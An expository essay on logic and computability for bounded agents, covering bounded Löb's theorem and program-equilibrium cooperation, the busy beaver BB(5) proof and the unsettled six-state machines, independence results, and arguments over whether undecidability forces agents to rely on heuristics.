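Löb's theorem also has a version for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Let □ₖA mean "A has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a formula about the number k. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that if T has a single proof that, for every k,

□ₖp(k) → p(k),

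then T also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. It matters that one proof covers every k. For any particular k, T can prove the implication by checking all the short proofs, even if p(k) is false.

Critch's proof follows Löb's while counting symbols. Löb's sentence S becomes a formula equivalent to "if this formula has a short enough proof for k, then p(k)". Most steps apply a general result to a particular k, which adds only about log k symbols, so the whole argument fits within the limit when k is large. The proof requires T to represent every computable function, write k in about log k symbols, and allow abbreviations in its proofs. T must also be able to verify a given proof with a second proof that isn't too much longer. Critch expected the increase in length to be only proportional to the length of the given proof in practical systems, but did not prove it.

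*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaced this last assumption with a theorem. In its system, which is based on PA and does not need abbreviations, verifying a proof of length ℓ takes a proof no longer than a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. This is enough because the proofs that need verifying are no longer than a fixed power of log k. But apart from very small values of k, even (log₂ k)¹⁶ is less than k only when k is above about 10³². The argument therefore guarantees nothing for search limits that a real computer could reach, although the true threshold may be much lower.

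#### Cooperation by proof

Critch applied the theorem to a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, though one might expect them to defect because each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got the answer wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

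Both copies cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with itself when its search limit is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This holds for every k, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem gives a proof of p(k) for all large k.

If T is sound, FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because T cannot prove that a defecting opponent will cooperate. Earlier designs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to one program made both defect. FairBot can cooperate with differently written programs that follow a similar rule.

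A failed search can be harder to predict. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If T is sound, the search must fail, because finding the proof would make the program cooperate, and the proven statement would be false. The program therefore defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows this. A longer proof does, so an agent with more time may be able to predict an agent that cannot predict itself within its own limit.

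### Finite worlds

Undecidability can remain even when we consider only finite worlds. Suppose a sentence describes computers and the links between them. Any real network has finitely many computers, so a program can check whether the sentence is true in that network by going through them all. The difficulty arises when a designer wants to know whether the sentence is true in every finite network, of any size.

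Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every sentence, whether some finite structure makes it true. The theorem, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) presents it in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, requires only that the language have a symbol for a relation between two objects, such as "is linked to". For any program p, one can write a sentence about time steps and memory cells which states how a run of p begins, that each step follows from the one before by p's instructions, and that p eventually halts. Some finite structure makes this sentence true exactly when p halts, so a program that could decide this for every sentence would solve the halting problem.

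Restricting attention to finite structures makes reasoning harder in one respect. A program can list the first-order sentences that are true in all structures, finite or infinite, because Gödel showed in 1929 that each of them has a proof, but no program can list the sentences that are true in all finite structures. For any program p, we can write a sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when p halts. If a program could list the sentences true in all finite structures, it would eventually list the negation of p's sentence whenever p never halts, so we could settle whether p halts by running p alongside it.

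Limiting the size of the structures restores decidability, because a program can then check every one. But there can be far too many to check. A single binary relation on 20 objects can hold in 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, different ways.

### Expressing less to reason faster

In the 1980s Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued that the more a language can express, the longer a reasoning system can take to work out what follows from sentences in it, so designers generally have to trade expressiveness against speed. Much of that time goes to sentences that allow more than one possibility. "Anna works in Oslo or Bergen" allows two, and 30 independent sentences like it allow over a billion combinations.

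Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman showed that a small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Their simpler language can combine descriptions with "and", and can describe someone who has a friend or someone whose friends are all doctors. A program can quickly determine whether everyone who fits one description must also fit another, in time proportional to the square of the descriptions' length. The larger language can also narrow a relation, as in "someone whose male friends are all doctors". This addition makes comparing descriptions at least as hard as determining whether a set of propositional claims is inconsistent.

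A designer can therefore choose a weaker language and always get an answer quickly, or choose a richer one and accept that the system will sometimes run out of time. This trade-off concerns the time needed to answer every question in a language, including the hardest. It is compatible with Gödel's speed-up theorem, which shows that stronger theories can have much shorter proofs of particular sentences. An agent that moves to a richer language may reach some of its old conclusions much faster but lose the guarantee that it can answer every question.

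## What happened when people tried to settle every small program?

No method answers every halting question, but people can still try to settle all programs of one size before moving to the next size up. Researchers and amateurs have been doing this since the 1960s with Turing machines, a very simple model of a computer. They have settled every machine with up to five states and are now working on six.

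### The longest run of a small machine

A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move one cell, and the next state. If the table has no entry for the current combination, the machine halts. Here is a machine with five states:

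| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | no entry: halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

One small Turing machine, started on a tape of 0s, halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with a given number of states can run before halting. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when it starts on a tape of 0s. Machines that never halt don't count.

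Anyone who knew BB(n) could settle every n-state machine by running it for BB(n) steps. A machine that has not halted by then never will. Any number larger than BB(n) would work too. A program that computed an upper bound on BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

However, BB(n) is limit computable. A program can run all the n-state machines side by side and report the longest run that has ended so far. The reported number eventually reaches BB(n), but the output never shows that it has. The search for BB(5) went much the same way. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in the table in 1989, and 35 years passed before anyone proved that no other five-state machine halts later.

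### Sorting 181,385,789 machines

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes that proof. Experts had long been pessimistic about such proofs. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady published a proof that BB(4) is 107 in 1983, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5). In 2022 Tristan Stérin, a graduate student, started an online collaboration to prove it. An anonymous contributor called mxdys completed the proof in 2024, building on two years of work by the others.

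A five-state table has ten entries, and each can be empty or contain one of 20 instructions, so there are 21¹⁰ tables, or about 16.7 trillion. Many of them differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never uses. The proof avoids these duplicates by filling in tables only as needed. It starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches an empty entry, then makes a new machine for each useful way of filling that entry. If a machine never halts, its remaining empty entries make no difference. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

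The collaboration wrote programs called deciders to sort the machines. A decider examines a machine and always stops with the answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Its definite answers are always right, but no decider can give a definite answer for every machine.

| Method | Machines that never halt | Machines that halt |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Tracking a window around the head | 6,005,142 | 0 |
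| Tracking repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 | 0 |
| Describing the tape with finite automata | 40 | 0 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |

Most machines are easy. Running each one for 130 steps and looking for loops settles almost 97% of them.

#### Finding loops

If the tape, the head's position and the state all match those at an earlier step, the machine will repeat itself forever. More often, the repeating pattern drifts along the tape. To find both kinds of loop, the decider records the state, the symbol read and the head's position at each step. It then looks for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row.

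If the head starts both rounds on the same cell, the machine repeats in place. If it starts each round on the rightmost cell it has reached so far, the pattern drifts to the right. For example, one five-state machine ends up repeating the same eight steps, two cells further right each time. Everything to the right of the head is blank at the start of each round, so each cell the head reads in the third round contains the same symbol as the corresponding cell in the second, and the same is true of all later rounds. The decider finds drift to the left in the same way.

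#### Tracking a window

Most of the other deciders look for a set of configurations, where a configuration is the tape's contents, the head's position and the state. The set must contain the starting configuration and no halting configurations, and every step from a configuration in the set must lead to another in the set. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. The set can include many configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe.

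The window decider keeps track only of the state, the symbol under the head and a few symbols on each side. Suppose it uses three on each side, and the machine is in state B reading 0, with 011 to the left and 100 to the right. Following its table, the machine writes 1, moves right and goes to state C. The head now reads 1 and has 111 to its left. The next two symbols to its right are 00, but the third is unknown because it was outside the window.

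The decider can still narrow down the possibilities. If the head has been on its new cell before, it last left that cell by moving left, and the symbols further right have not changed since. If it has never been there, those symbols are all 0. The decider therefore keeps a list of each group of three symbols that was to the right of the head when it moved left. The list initially contains only 000. The decider then considers each group on the list that begins with 00. When the head moves left, the decider does the same with a list for the other side.

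The decider continues until it finds no new windows. Each window consists of seven cells and one of five states, so there are at most 5 × 2⁷ = 640 windows, and the process must end. If the table has an entry for every window found, the machine never halts. If an entry is missing, the decider returns "unknown", because the machine may never reach that window. The decider can settle some machines only if it also records, on each cell, the states in which the head has visited it.

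#### The machines that were left

Each increase in size required new methods. Tracking windows and looking for loops settle all but two of the four-state machines, and tracking repeated blocks settles those two. For five states, the collaboration also needed finite automata, which are devices that read a string of symbols using a fixed amount of memory. Finding the automata took up to several weeks of computation, but checking them is quick, so the final proof only checks them.

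Thirteen machines still needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, goes into a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far more than any computer could carry out one by one. Another, Skelet #17, was among 43 machines that the programmer Georgi Georgiev, nicknamed Skelet, could not settle in 2003. Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that it never halts. The formal version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

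Mxdys assembled the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and reused Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen's Coq proofs for 12 of the 13 machines. Coq verifies that the deciders are correct and then runs them on all the machines. This is a much higher standard of proof than Brady's for four states, because he examined the last machines by reading printouts of their behaviour. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, accepted the five-state paper for 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the searchers' monthly bulletin. In July 2026 contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, most of it with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki.

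### Six states

With six states, the same way of filling in tables produces about 33 billion machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, only 1,303 of these were unsettled by 30 October 2026, or 608 if machines are counted as one when settling one would settle the others. The smaller count had been 964 in early September, and BusyBeaverWiki credits much of that month's faster progress to AI systems.

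Some six-state machines run for an extraordinarily long time before halting. A tower of 65,536 twos, in which each two is the exponent of the one below it, equals an enormous number, and BB(6) is larger than a tower of twos whose height is that number. The collaboration could run every halting five-state machine to the end, but it sometimes has to prove that a six-state machine halts without running it step by step. Even if someone proved the value of BB(6), nobody could settle machines by running them that long.

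#### Antihydra

Whether some of the unsettled machines halt depends on hard mathematical problems. The best known of these machines is Antihydra, which the searchers identified in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* shows that its behaviour follows a simple rule. The rule starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. A score starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even number and goes down by 1 for each odd number. After these eight numbers, the score is 10. Antihydra halts if the score ever reaches −1, which means that more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared.

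The machine stores the score and the current number minus 4 as the lengths of two blocks of 1s on its tape. The searchers have followed the rule for 2³⁸ steps, or about 275 billion, and the score was then above 137 billion.

If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, Antihydra would almost certainly never halt. Let q be the chance that the score ever falls one below its present value. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall by one three times, so q = ½ + ½q³. The solution that applies here is about 0.618. The chance of falling from 137 billion to −1 is therefore about 0.618 raised to the power of 137 billion, which is less than 1 in 10²⁸ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰.

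But the numbers follow a fixed rule, and nobody has proved that it produces odd and even numbers the way coin tosses would. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a hard problem which states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The searchers call machines like Antihydra "Cryptids" and have found more than a dozen with six states. One of them has an estimated 40% chance of halting. Blanchard and colleagues predict, in the tradition of Radó and Brady, that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

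#### Unsolved or unprovable?

Antihydra is unsolved, meaning that nobody has proved whether it halts. A machine is independent of a theory if the theory can prove neither that it halts nor that it runs forever. An unsolved machine may not be independent, since a proof may exist that nobody has found yet, as was the case for two decades with Skelet #17. Nobody has shown that any six-state machine is independent of PA or of set theory.

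If a machine halts, PA can prove that it halts. So if PA can neither prove nor disprove that Antihydra halts, then Antihydra runs forever. A proof that the question is independent of PA would also prove that Antihydra never halts, and would use assumptions that go beyond PA.

### Machines that set theory cannot settle

People have built larger machines that standard set theory can prove neither to halt nor to run forever, if it is consistent and proves no false claim that a program halts. The usual method is to write a program that goes through all possible proofs from the axioms and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. A compiler then turns the program into the table of a Turing machine. If set theory is consistent, the machine never halts, but by the second incompleteness theorem set theory cannot prove this.

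BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the successive records, including these:

| States | Date | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
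| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The 7,910-state machine instead tests a combinatorial statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has not published a proof that set theory can neither prove nor disprove it. Aaronson explains in *Three announcements* that proving this machine runs for ever also requires an assumption stronger than the consistency of set theory. O'Rear removed that requirement with a machine that searches directly for a contradiction in set theory.

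Later records came from better compilers and simpler programs. Wade, for example, left out one of the axioms of set theory, because if the remaining axioms are consistent, so is the full set. The discoverers of the three smallest machines, or their collaborators, used AI to write formal proofs about the machines in Coq, now called Rocq.

These machines also limit which busy beaver numbers set theory can determine. Suppose set theory is consistent and proves that BB(215) is some number b. It can also prove, by simulating the 215-state machine, that the machine has not halted after b steps. Together, these would prove that the machine never halts, and so that set theory is consistent. But a consistent set theory cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the value of BB(215), or of BB(n) for any larger n.

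Nobody knows the smallest n for which standard set theory can't determine BB(n). It is at least 6, because the proof for five states uses only standard set theory, and at most 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20, and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025) he considered lowering this to 7, 8 or 9 after learning how large BB(6) is. Gödel's theorem is known to prevent a proof of the value only from 215 states up, and the obstacles at six may just be very hard mathematics.

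The limit also depends on the axioms. Adding the consistency of set theory as an axiom settles the 215-state machine, but the enlarged theory cannot settle some other machine. In February 2026, Matthew House built a 493-state machine that set theory cannot settle even with an added axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

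## Do the theorems force an agent to rely on heuristics?

An agent may have to act before it knows whether a program will halt, and for some programs its axioms will never tell it. This suggests an argument that the theorems force agents to rely on heuristics, which are cheap procedures that sometimes give no answer or a wrong one:

1. No program settles every question in a language that includes arithmetic.
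2. An agent has to act anyway, and the best action sometimes depends on the answer to such a question.
3. The agent therefore has to use a method that is sometimes silent or wrong.

The theorems always leave an agent the option of giving no answer, and an agent that gives no answer forms no false belief. The conclusion that it must rely on heuristics therefore confuses failing to answer with answering wrongly.

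### Error, silence or an endless search

Let A be any program that takes the text of another program and tries to determine whether that program halts. As in the proof that no program decides the halting problem, we can write a program K that runs A on K's text and then does the opposite of what A predicts, so "halts" and "never halts" are both wrong answers. Given K, A must therefore give a wrong answer, answer "don't know", or run forever. The same is true of any program that tries to determine which sentences of arithmetic are true, because "K halts" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic.

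The designer can choose between these failures. A program that answers "don't know" to every question is never wrong. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) describes a more useful tester, which runs a program of length n for up to 9^(9ⁿ) steps. It answers "halts" if the program stops, "never halts" if the program returns to an earlier configuration, and "don't know" otherwise. Its "halts" and "never halts" answers are always correct, as are those of the deciders for five-state Turing machines. The theorems therefore do not force an agent to believe anything false.

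As Valmari notes, one can replace every "don't know" with a guess or an endless loop. Replacing every wrong guess or endless loop with "don't know" is impossible in general. Consider a program that runs p and answers "halts" if p stops. It is right about every program that halts and runs forever on all the others. If we could make it answer "don't know" whenever it would otherwise run forever, that answer would mean that p never halts, and we could decide the halting problem. Similarly, suppose an agent always guesses whether a program halts. If a program could pick out the agent's wrong guesses, it could reverse them and so decide the halting problem. An agent that always guesses therefore has no general way to recognise its own mistakes.

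### When silence is costly

An agent that declines to answer a question must still choose what to do, and doing nothing also has consequences. Suppose it can install a program that will earn $10 if it finishes and cost $1,000 if it hangs. If the agent can't find out which will happen, it should install the program only if it is more than about 99% sure that the program will finish, so at 95% it should decline. If the program would have finished, the agent misses out on $10 without having believed anything false.

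Deadlines make such losses common. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) gives the example of an antique chair that somebody is about to sit on. A warning is useful only if it comes before anyone could examine the chair properly. Without a deadline, an agent that is allowed to revise its answers can eventually settle on the right answer to every halting question, but some of its answers may be wrong at any given moment.

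The agent also has no general test for whether more searching would help. No program can compute, for every sentence, a length within which PA must have a proof if it has one at all, because checking all proofs up to that length would decide what PA proves, which no program can do. So any computable rule that always ends the search eventually will abandon some searches that would have succeeded.

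### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply the choice between error and silence to AI systems. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain.
- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

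Their main theorem is that no system has all three. One task they use is determining whether a program halts on every input. In the simplest case, the system A is deterministic and always finishes. The test program runs A on the test program's own text. It loops forever if A answers that the test program always halts, and otherwise returns 0. If A is accurate, it cannot give that answer, so the test program returns 0 on every input and therefore always halts. People who trust A can follow this proof, but A has to abstain.

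A more complex test program covers systems that behave randomly or sometimes never finish. It takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, the test program runs P on the same two inputs and returns "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise it returns 0.

- If A is accurate, the test program always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P always halts.
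- Suppose A could reach that verdict about the test program itself. Given its own text and the record of that verdict, the test program would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible. So an accurate A never reaches the verdict.

The people's proof assumes, without proving it, that A is accurate. If A assumed the same about itself, it could conclude by the same steps that the test program always halts, which would then be false. A therefore doesn't lack an insight that people have. If A is accurate, others can safely assume so, but A cannot safely use that assumption in its own answers. This resembles the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent can trust a weaker theory but not its own.

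The theorem also doesn't force A to make mistakes, because A can abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The only requirement A fails is to solve everything that people can prove. A new system trained to handle A's test program fails it too, because the new system has a test program of its own.

A version with a time limit applies to bounded agents. For any number of steps T, there is a program that halts only if A answers that it won't halt within T steps. If A gives this answer in less than about T steps, the program halts in time and the answer is false. An accurate A must therefore abstain if A works for less than about T steps, even though there is a short proof, assuming that A is accurate, that the program does not halt within T steps. More time helps here, because if A takes longer than T steps to answer, the program halts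 too late to make the answer false.

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement that answers always be correct. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it has some chance of answering "halts", that chance is within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts, and similarly for "does not halt". For every calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but on which the system always abstains. A system can fail this standard without ever answering wrongly. For example, a system that answers "halts" half the time and abstains the other half on a program that is certain to halt is not calibrated, because 0.5 is more than 0.25 away from 1.

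### Heuristics without Gödel

The case for heuristics doesn't depend on the theorems. Cherniak argued in 1981 that people are in a "finitary predicament", with fixed limits on their time and mental capacity, and that a creature with the resources of a galaxy would be in it too. Every belief p has infinitely many consequences, including "p and p" and "p and p and p". Someone who spent a lifetime deriving these would have no time for the inferences that survival depends on. So it is rational not to make most valid inferences. On Cherniak's account, a rational agent needs to make only the inferences that are feasible for it and seem useful.

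Cherniak developed this argument in a 1984 paper and a 1986 book, and his *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) adds an estimate. A computer could test whether a set of beliefs is consistent by checking every combination of true and false. Even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, it could have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ combinations since the beginning of the universe. A set of 138 independent propositions has more than 3 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would not have finished.

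The estimate applies only to this method. Modern programs often handle thousands of propositions by ruling out many combinations at once, although no known method is fast on every set. The claim that people cannot avoid shortcuts even for this task therefore depends on an unproved assumption like P ≠ NP.

Searching one's own memory poses the same problem. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), Cherniak argues that people have too many beliefs to go through before each decision. They store beliefs by subject and search only the groups that seem relevant, which is faster but less reliable. Large groups take too long to search, but if the groups are too small, people often miss the belief they need. Cherniak's example is a man who knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, but uses the match to look into a petrol tank. He has filed the match under sources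 of light, so he never puts the two beliefs together.

Cherniak pointed out in a 1988 article that standard models of rationality require an agent to determine whether any given sentence of first-order logic follows from its premises, which no program can do because first-order logic is undecidable. But Cherniak bases the case for "quick-and-dirty" methods on the resources that reasoning requires.

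A heuristic does not solve the hard problem it replaces. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, show that if P ≠ NP, every fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem (one at least as hard as every problem in NP) fails on infinitely many inputs. If a heuristic were wrong on only finitely many inputs, one could store the correct answers to those inputs in a table and obtain a fast method that is always right, which P ≠ NP rules out.

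Valmari uses the same device to show that every method of testing whether programs halt fails on infinitely many programs, although no single program makes every method fail. An agent with unlimited time could replace its heuristic for a problem in NP with a slow method that is always right, but no such method exists for the halting problem. The proof of this does not depend on P ≠ NP.

### Deciding how long to think

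In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one, which he called satisficing. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this with a traveller who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. The traveller considers rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. This saves effort, but it can mean rejecting an excellent $100 room six miles away and booking a barely adequate one for $149.

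Simon distinguished between asking what the best solution to a problem is, such as the optimal diet, and asking how someone would find one. Satisficing concerns the search. It works well when an agent can recognise a good enough option and can expect to find one. An agent searching for a proof can easily recognise one, but there may be no proof to find, so it has to decide when to lower its standards or give up.

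That decision also takes thought, which leads to a regress. In Thorstad's example, someone deciding how much to save for retirement can first decide how to make that decision, and before that, how to choose a way of making it, and so on. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and satisficing. Thorstad objects that satisficing requires a standard for what is good enough and an order in which to consider the options, and the agent may have to deliberate about both. Cherniak suggested that the regress ends for people because they choose many of their inferences automatically, through habit or evolved mechanisms.

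Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. That answer is irrational, but letting most quick answers through can still be rational, because checking them all would take too much effort. People also face only the decisions they are able to make, usually those at the first few levels. At higher levels, the best choice may be not to deliberate at all.

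This explains how an agent can act rationally without completing an infinite series of deliberations. But it doesn't identify the best choice at each level. On Thorstad's view, a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has a higher expected utility, and an agent may be unable to calculate whether that condition is met. Thinking at a higher level doesn't remove the difficulty with proofs either, because no program can determine in general whether a search for a proof will succeed.

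In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging an agent's whole program instead of its individual decisions. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine would achieve higher expected utility in the environments the agent will face. Slow thinking counts against a program because the world changes while the program runs. The best program may therefore use rules that are sometimes wrong, and it needs to reason about its own reasoning only where the benefit outweighs the time spent.

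A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so at least one of them is as good as any other. The designer has to find it, which may be much harder than anything the agent has to do. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if it matches the best one on large enough problems when given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor.

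### Are undecidable questions too exotic to matter?

One objection to the original argument is that agents would need heuristics even if Gödel had been wrong. This is true of any agent with limited time, even one that reasons only in Presburger arithmetic.

*Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) reports Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen's result that the share of arithmetic sentences of length n that are true but unprovable stays above some fixed positive number as n grows. This seems to refute another objection, that undecidable sentences are too strange to matter in practice.

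The proof uses sentences that each say a particular string of 0s and 1s cannot be compressed by half, meaning that no program of up to half its length prints it. This is true of almost all strings. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits but fewer than 2⁵¹ programs of up to 50 bits, so fewer than one string in 500 trillion can be compressed by half. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove such a sentence about any very long string. Otherwise, a short program could search PA's proofs for the first one showing that a string of a given length cannot be compressed by half, then print that string. The program would be far shorter than half the string's length.

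This result is weaker evidence than it appears. The share is positive because such a sentence consists of the string and a fixed number of extra bits. If there were 100 extra bits, these sentences would make up only about one in 10³⁰. An unprovable sentence can also be very easy to guess, since an agent that assumed every long random string was incompressible would almost never be wrong.

For programs, the share of hard cases depends on the programming language. Valmari imagines a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. It can express everything that C++ can, but almost all its programs are trivial. In a language where every program can end with a block of arbitrary data that it can read, the result is the opposite. There is some fixed share such that every method that never gives a wrong answer has to abstain on at least that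 share of programs, once one counts all programs up to a large enough length. (The question here is whether each program halts when given its own text.)

Counting all sentences or programs is therefore a poor way to estimate how often an agent will encounter undecidable ones, which depends on what the agent has to reason about. Panigrahy and Sharan use test programs that all refer to the system being tested, and they suggest that programs might plausibly call a general-purpose AI system in this way.

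### What more resources cannot do

The best reply to both objections is that the theorems prevent an agent from eliminating heuristics by adding time and memory. For Presburger arithmetic, one short program answers every question if it can run for long enough. For the halting problem, a method that is right about every program up to length n must itself be at least about n characters long, as Valmari shows by adapting an earlier result:

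1. Suppose a method M never gives a wrong answer, always finishes, and abstains only on programs longer than n.
2. Write a program P that goes through all programs in order of length, runs each one that M says will halt, and stops when M first answers "don't know". M must eventually abstain, because it would otherwise decide the halting problem, so P halts.
3. P runs every halting program of length up to n to the end, so it takes longer than any of them. P is therefore not one of them, and must be longer than n.
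4. P consists of M and a fixed amount of extra text, so M can be shorter than n by at most a fixed amount.

If an agent's program is a million characters long, faster hardware will not let it decide whether each program of two million characters halts, unless the fixed amount in step 4 is very large. It would need a longer program or new axioms, containing information that it could not have computed itself. A correct table of answers exists for programs up to any given length, because there are only finitely many such programs, but no single program can produce all these tables. An agent with unlimited time and memory could therefore give up its shortcuts for Presburger arithmetic, but on some halting questions it would still guess wrongly, abstain or run forever.

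## How do shortcuts about one's own language fail?

An agent needs some heuristics about its own sentences, proofs and programs. These heuristics work in most cases and fail in predictable ones. Some failures occur because the agent's language can describe the agent itself. Others would occur even without self-reference, because the agent checks a property that is easier to check than the one it cares about.

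### Dropping the quotation marks

Disquotation is the rule of treating "'S' is true" as equivalent to S. If Anna says "The bridge is closed" and Ben trusts her, he concludes that the bridge is closed. If he has just driven across the bridge, he concludes that what she said is not true. Similar rules let us infer what people believe from what they say. If people sincerely say "S", they believe that S, and if they refuse to say it when asked, they don't believe it.

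In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2026) describes these rules as heuristics that sometimes give contradictory results. They need adjusting even in easy cases. For example, when Anna says "I am hungry", Ben does not conclude that he himself is hungry.

The best-known failure involves the liar sentence, "What I am saying is not true". Disquotation, the rule that "S" is true if and only if S, implies that what the speaker is saying is true if and only if it is not. Some philosophers respond by weakening logic. Williamson objects that they are treating the output of a heuristic as reliable data and complicating their theory to fit it, as a statistician might fit a curve to faulty measurements. He keeps classical logic and restricts disquotation to cases where someone who utters "S" thereby says that S. On this view,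 a person who utters the liar sentence says nothing, so the rule does not apply.

An agent that uses disquotation would still have to recognise the sentences to which it doesn't apply, and no program can do this in every case. For any program p, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that amounts to "p halts, or this sentence is not true". If p halts, the sentence is true and harmless. If p runs for ever, the first half is false, which leaves a liar sentence. A program that could always separate harmless sentences from paradoxical ones would therefore solve the halting problem. The agent can avoid the paradoxes by using disquotation only for sentences that don't mention truth, the lowest step of Tarski's hierarchy, but it then loses many harmless uses.

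#### Two names for one person

The rules for belief fail even without a liar sentence. George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair. Suppose Clara doesn't know this and sincerely says "George Orwell wrote *1984*" and "Eric Blair did not write *1984*". By the rule for sincere statements, she believes that Orwell wrote the book and that Blair did not. Since they are the same man, she seems to believe a contradiction, although she has made no mistake in reasoning. She also refuses to say "Eric Blair wrote *1984*", so by the rule for refusals she does not believe that he wrote it. Together, the two rules imply that Clara both believes and does not believe that this man wrote the book.

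Philosophers call such cases Frege puzzles, after the German logician Gottlob Frege. Kripke found a version with only one name, in which Peter has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman but doesn't realise they are the same person.

For Williamson, what a person believes is the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. On this view, one of Clara's two sentences about who wrote the book affirms the same claim that the other denies. To predict what she will say and do, we sometimes have to add the "guise" under which she thinks of the claim, such as the name "George Orwell". Williamson compares guises to the correction terms scientists add to a simple model when they know where it goes wrong.

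A reasoner who accepts "If that is gorse, that is prickly" and "That is gorse" feels compelled to conclude "That is prickly". The philosopher Harvey Lederman objects that Williamson's account cannot explain this compulsion in terms of what the sentences mean. Williamson replies that meaning alone could not explain it, because the compulsion can disappear if the second premise is "That is furze", although "furze" and "gorse" mean the same.

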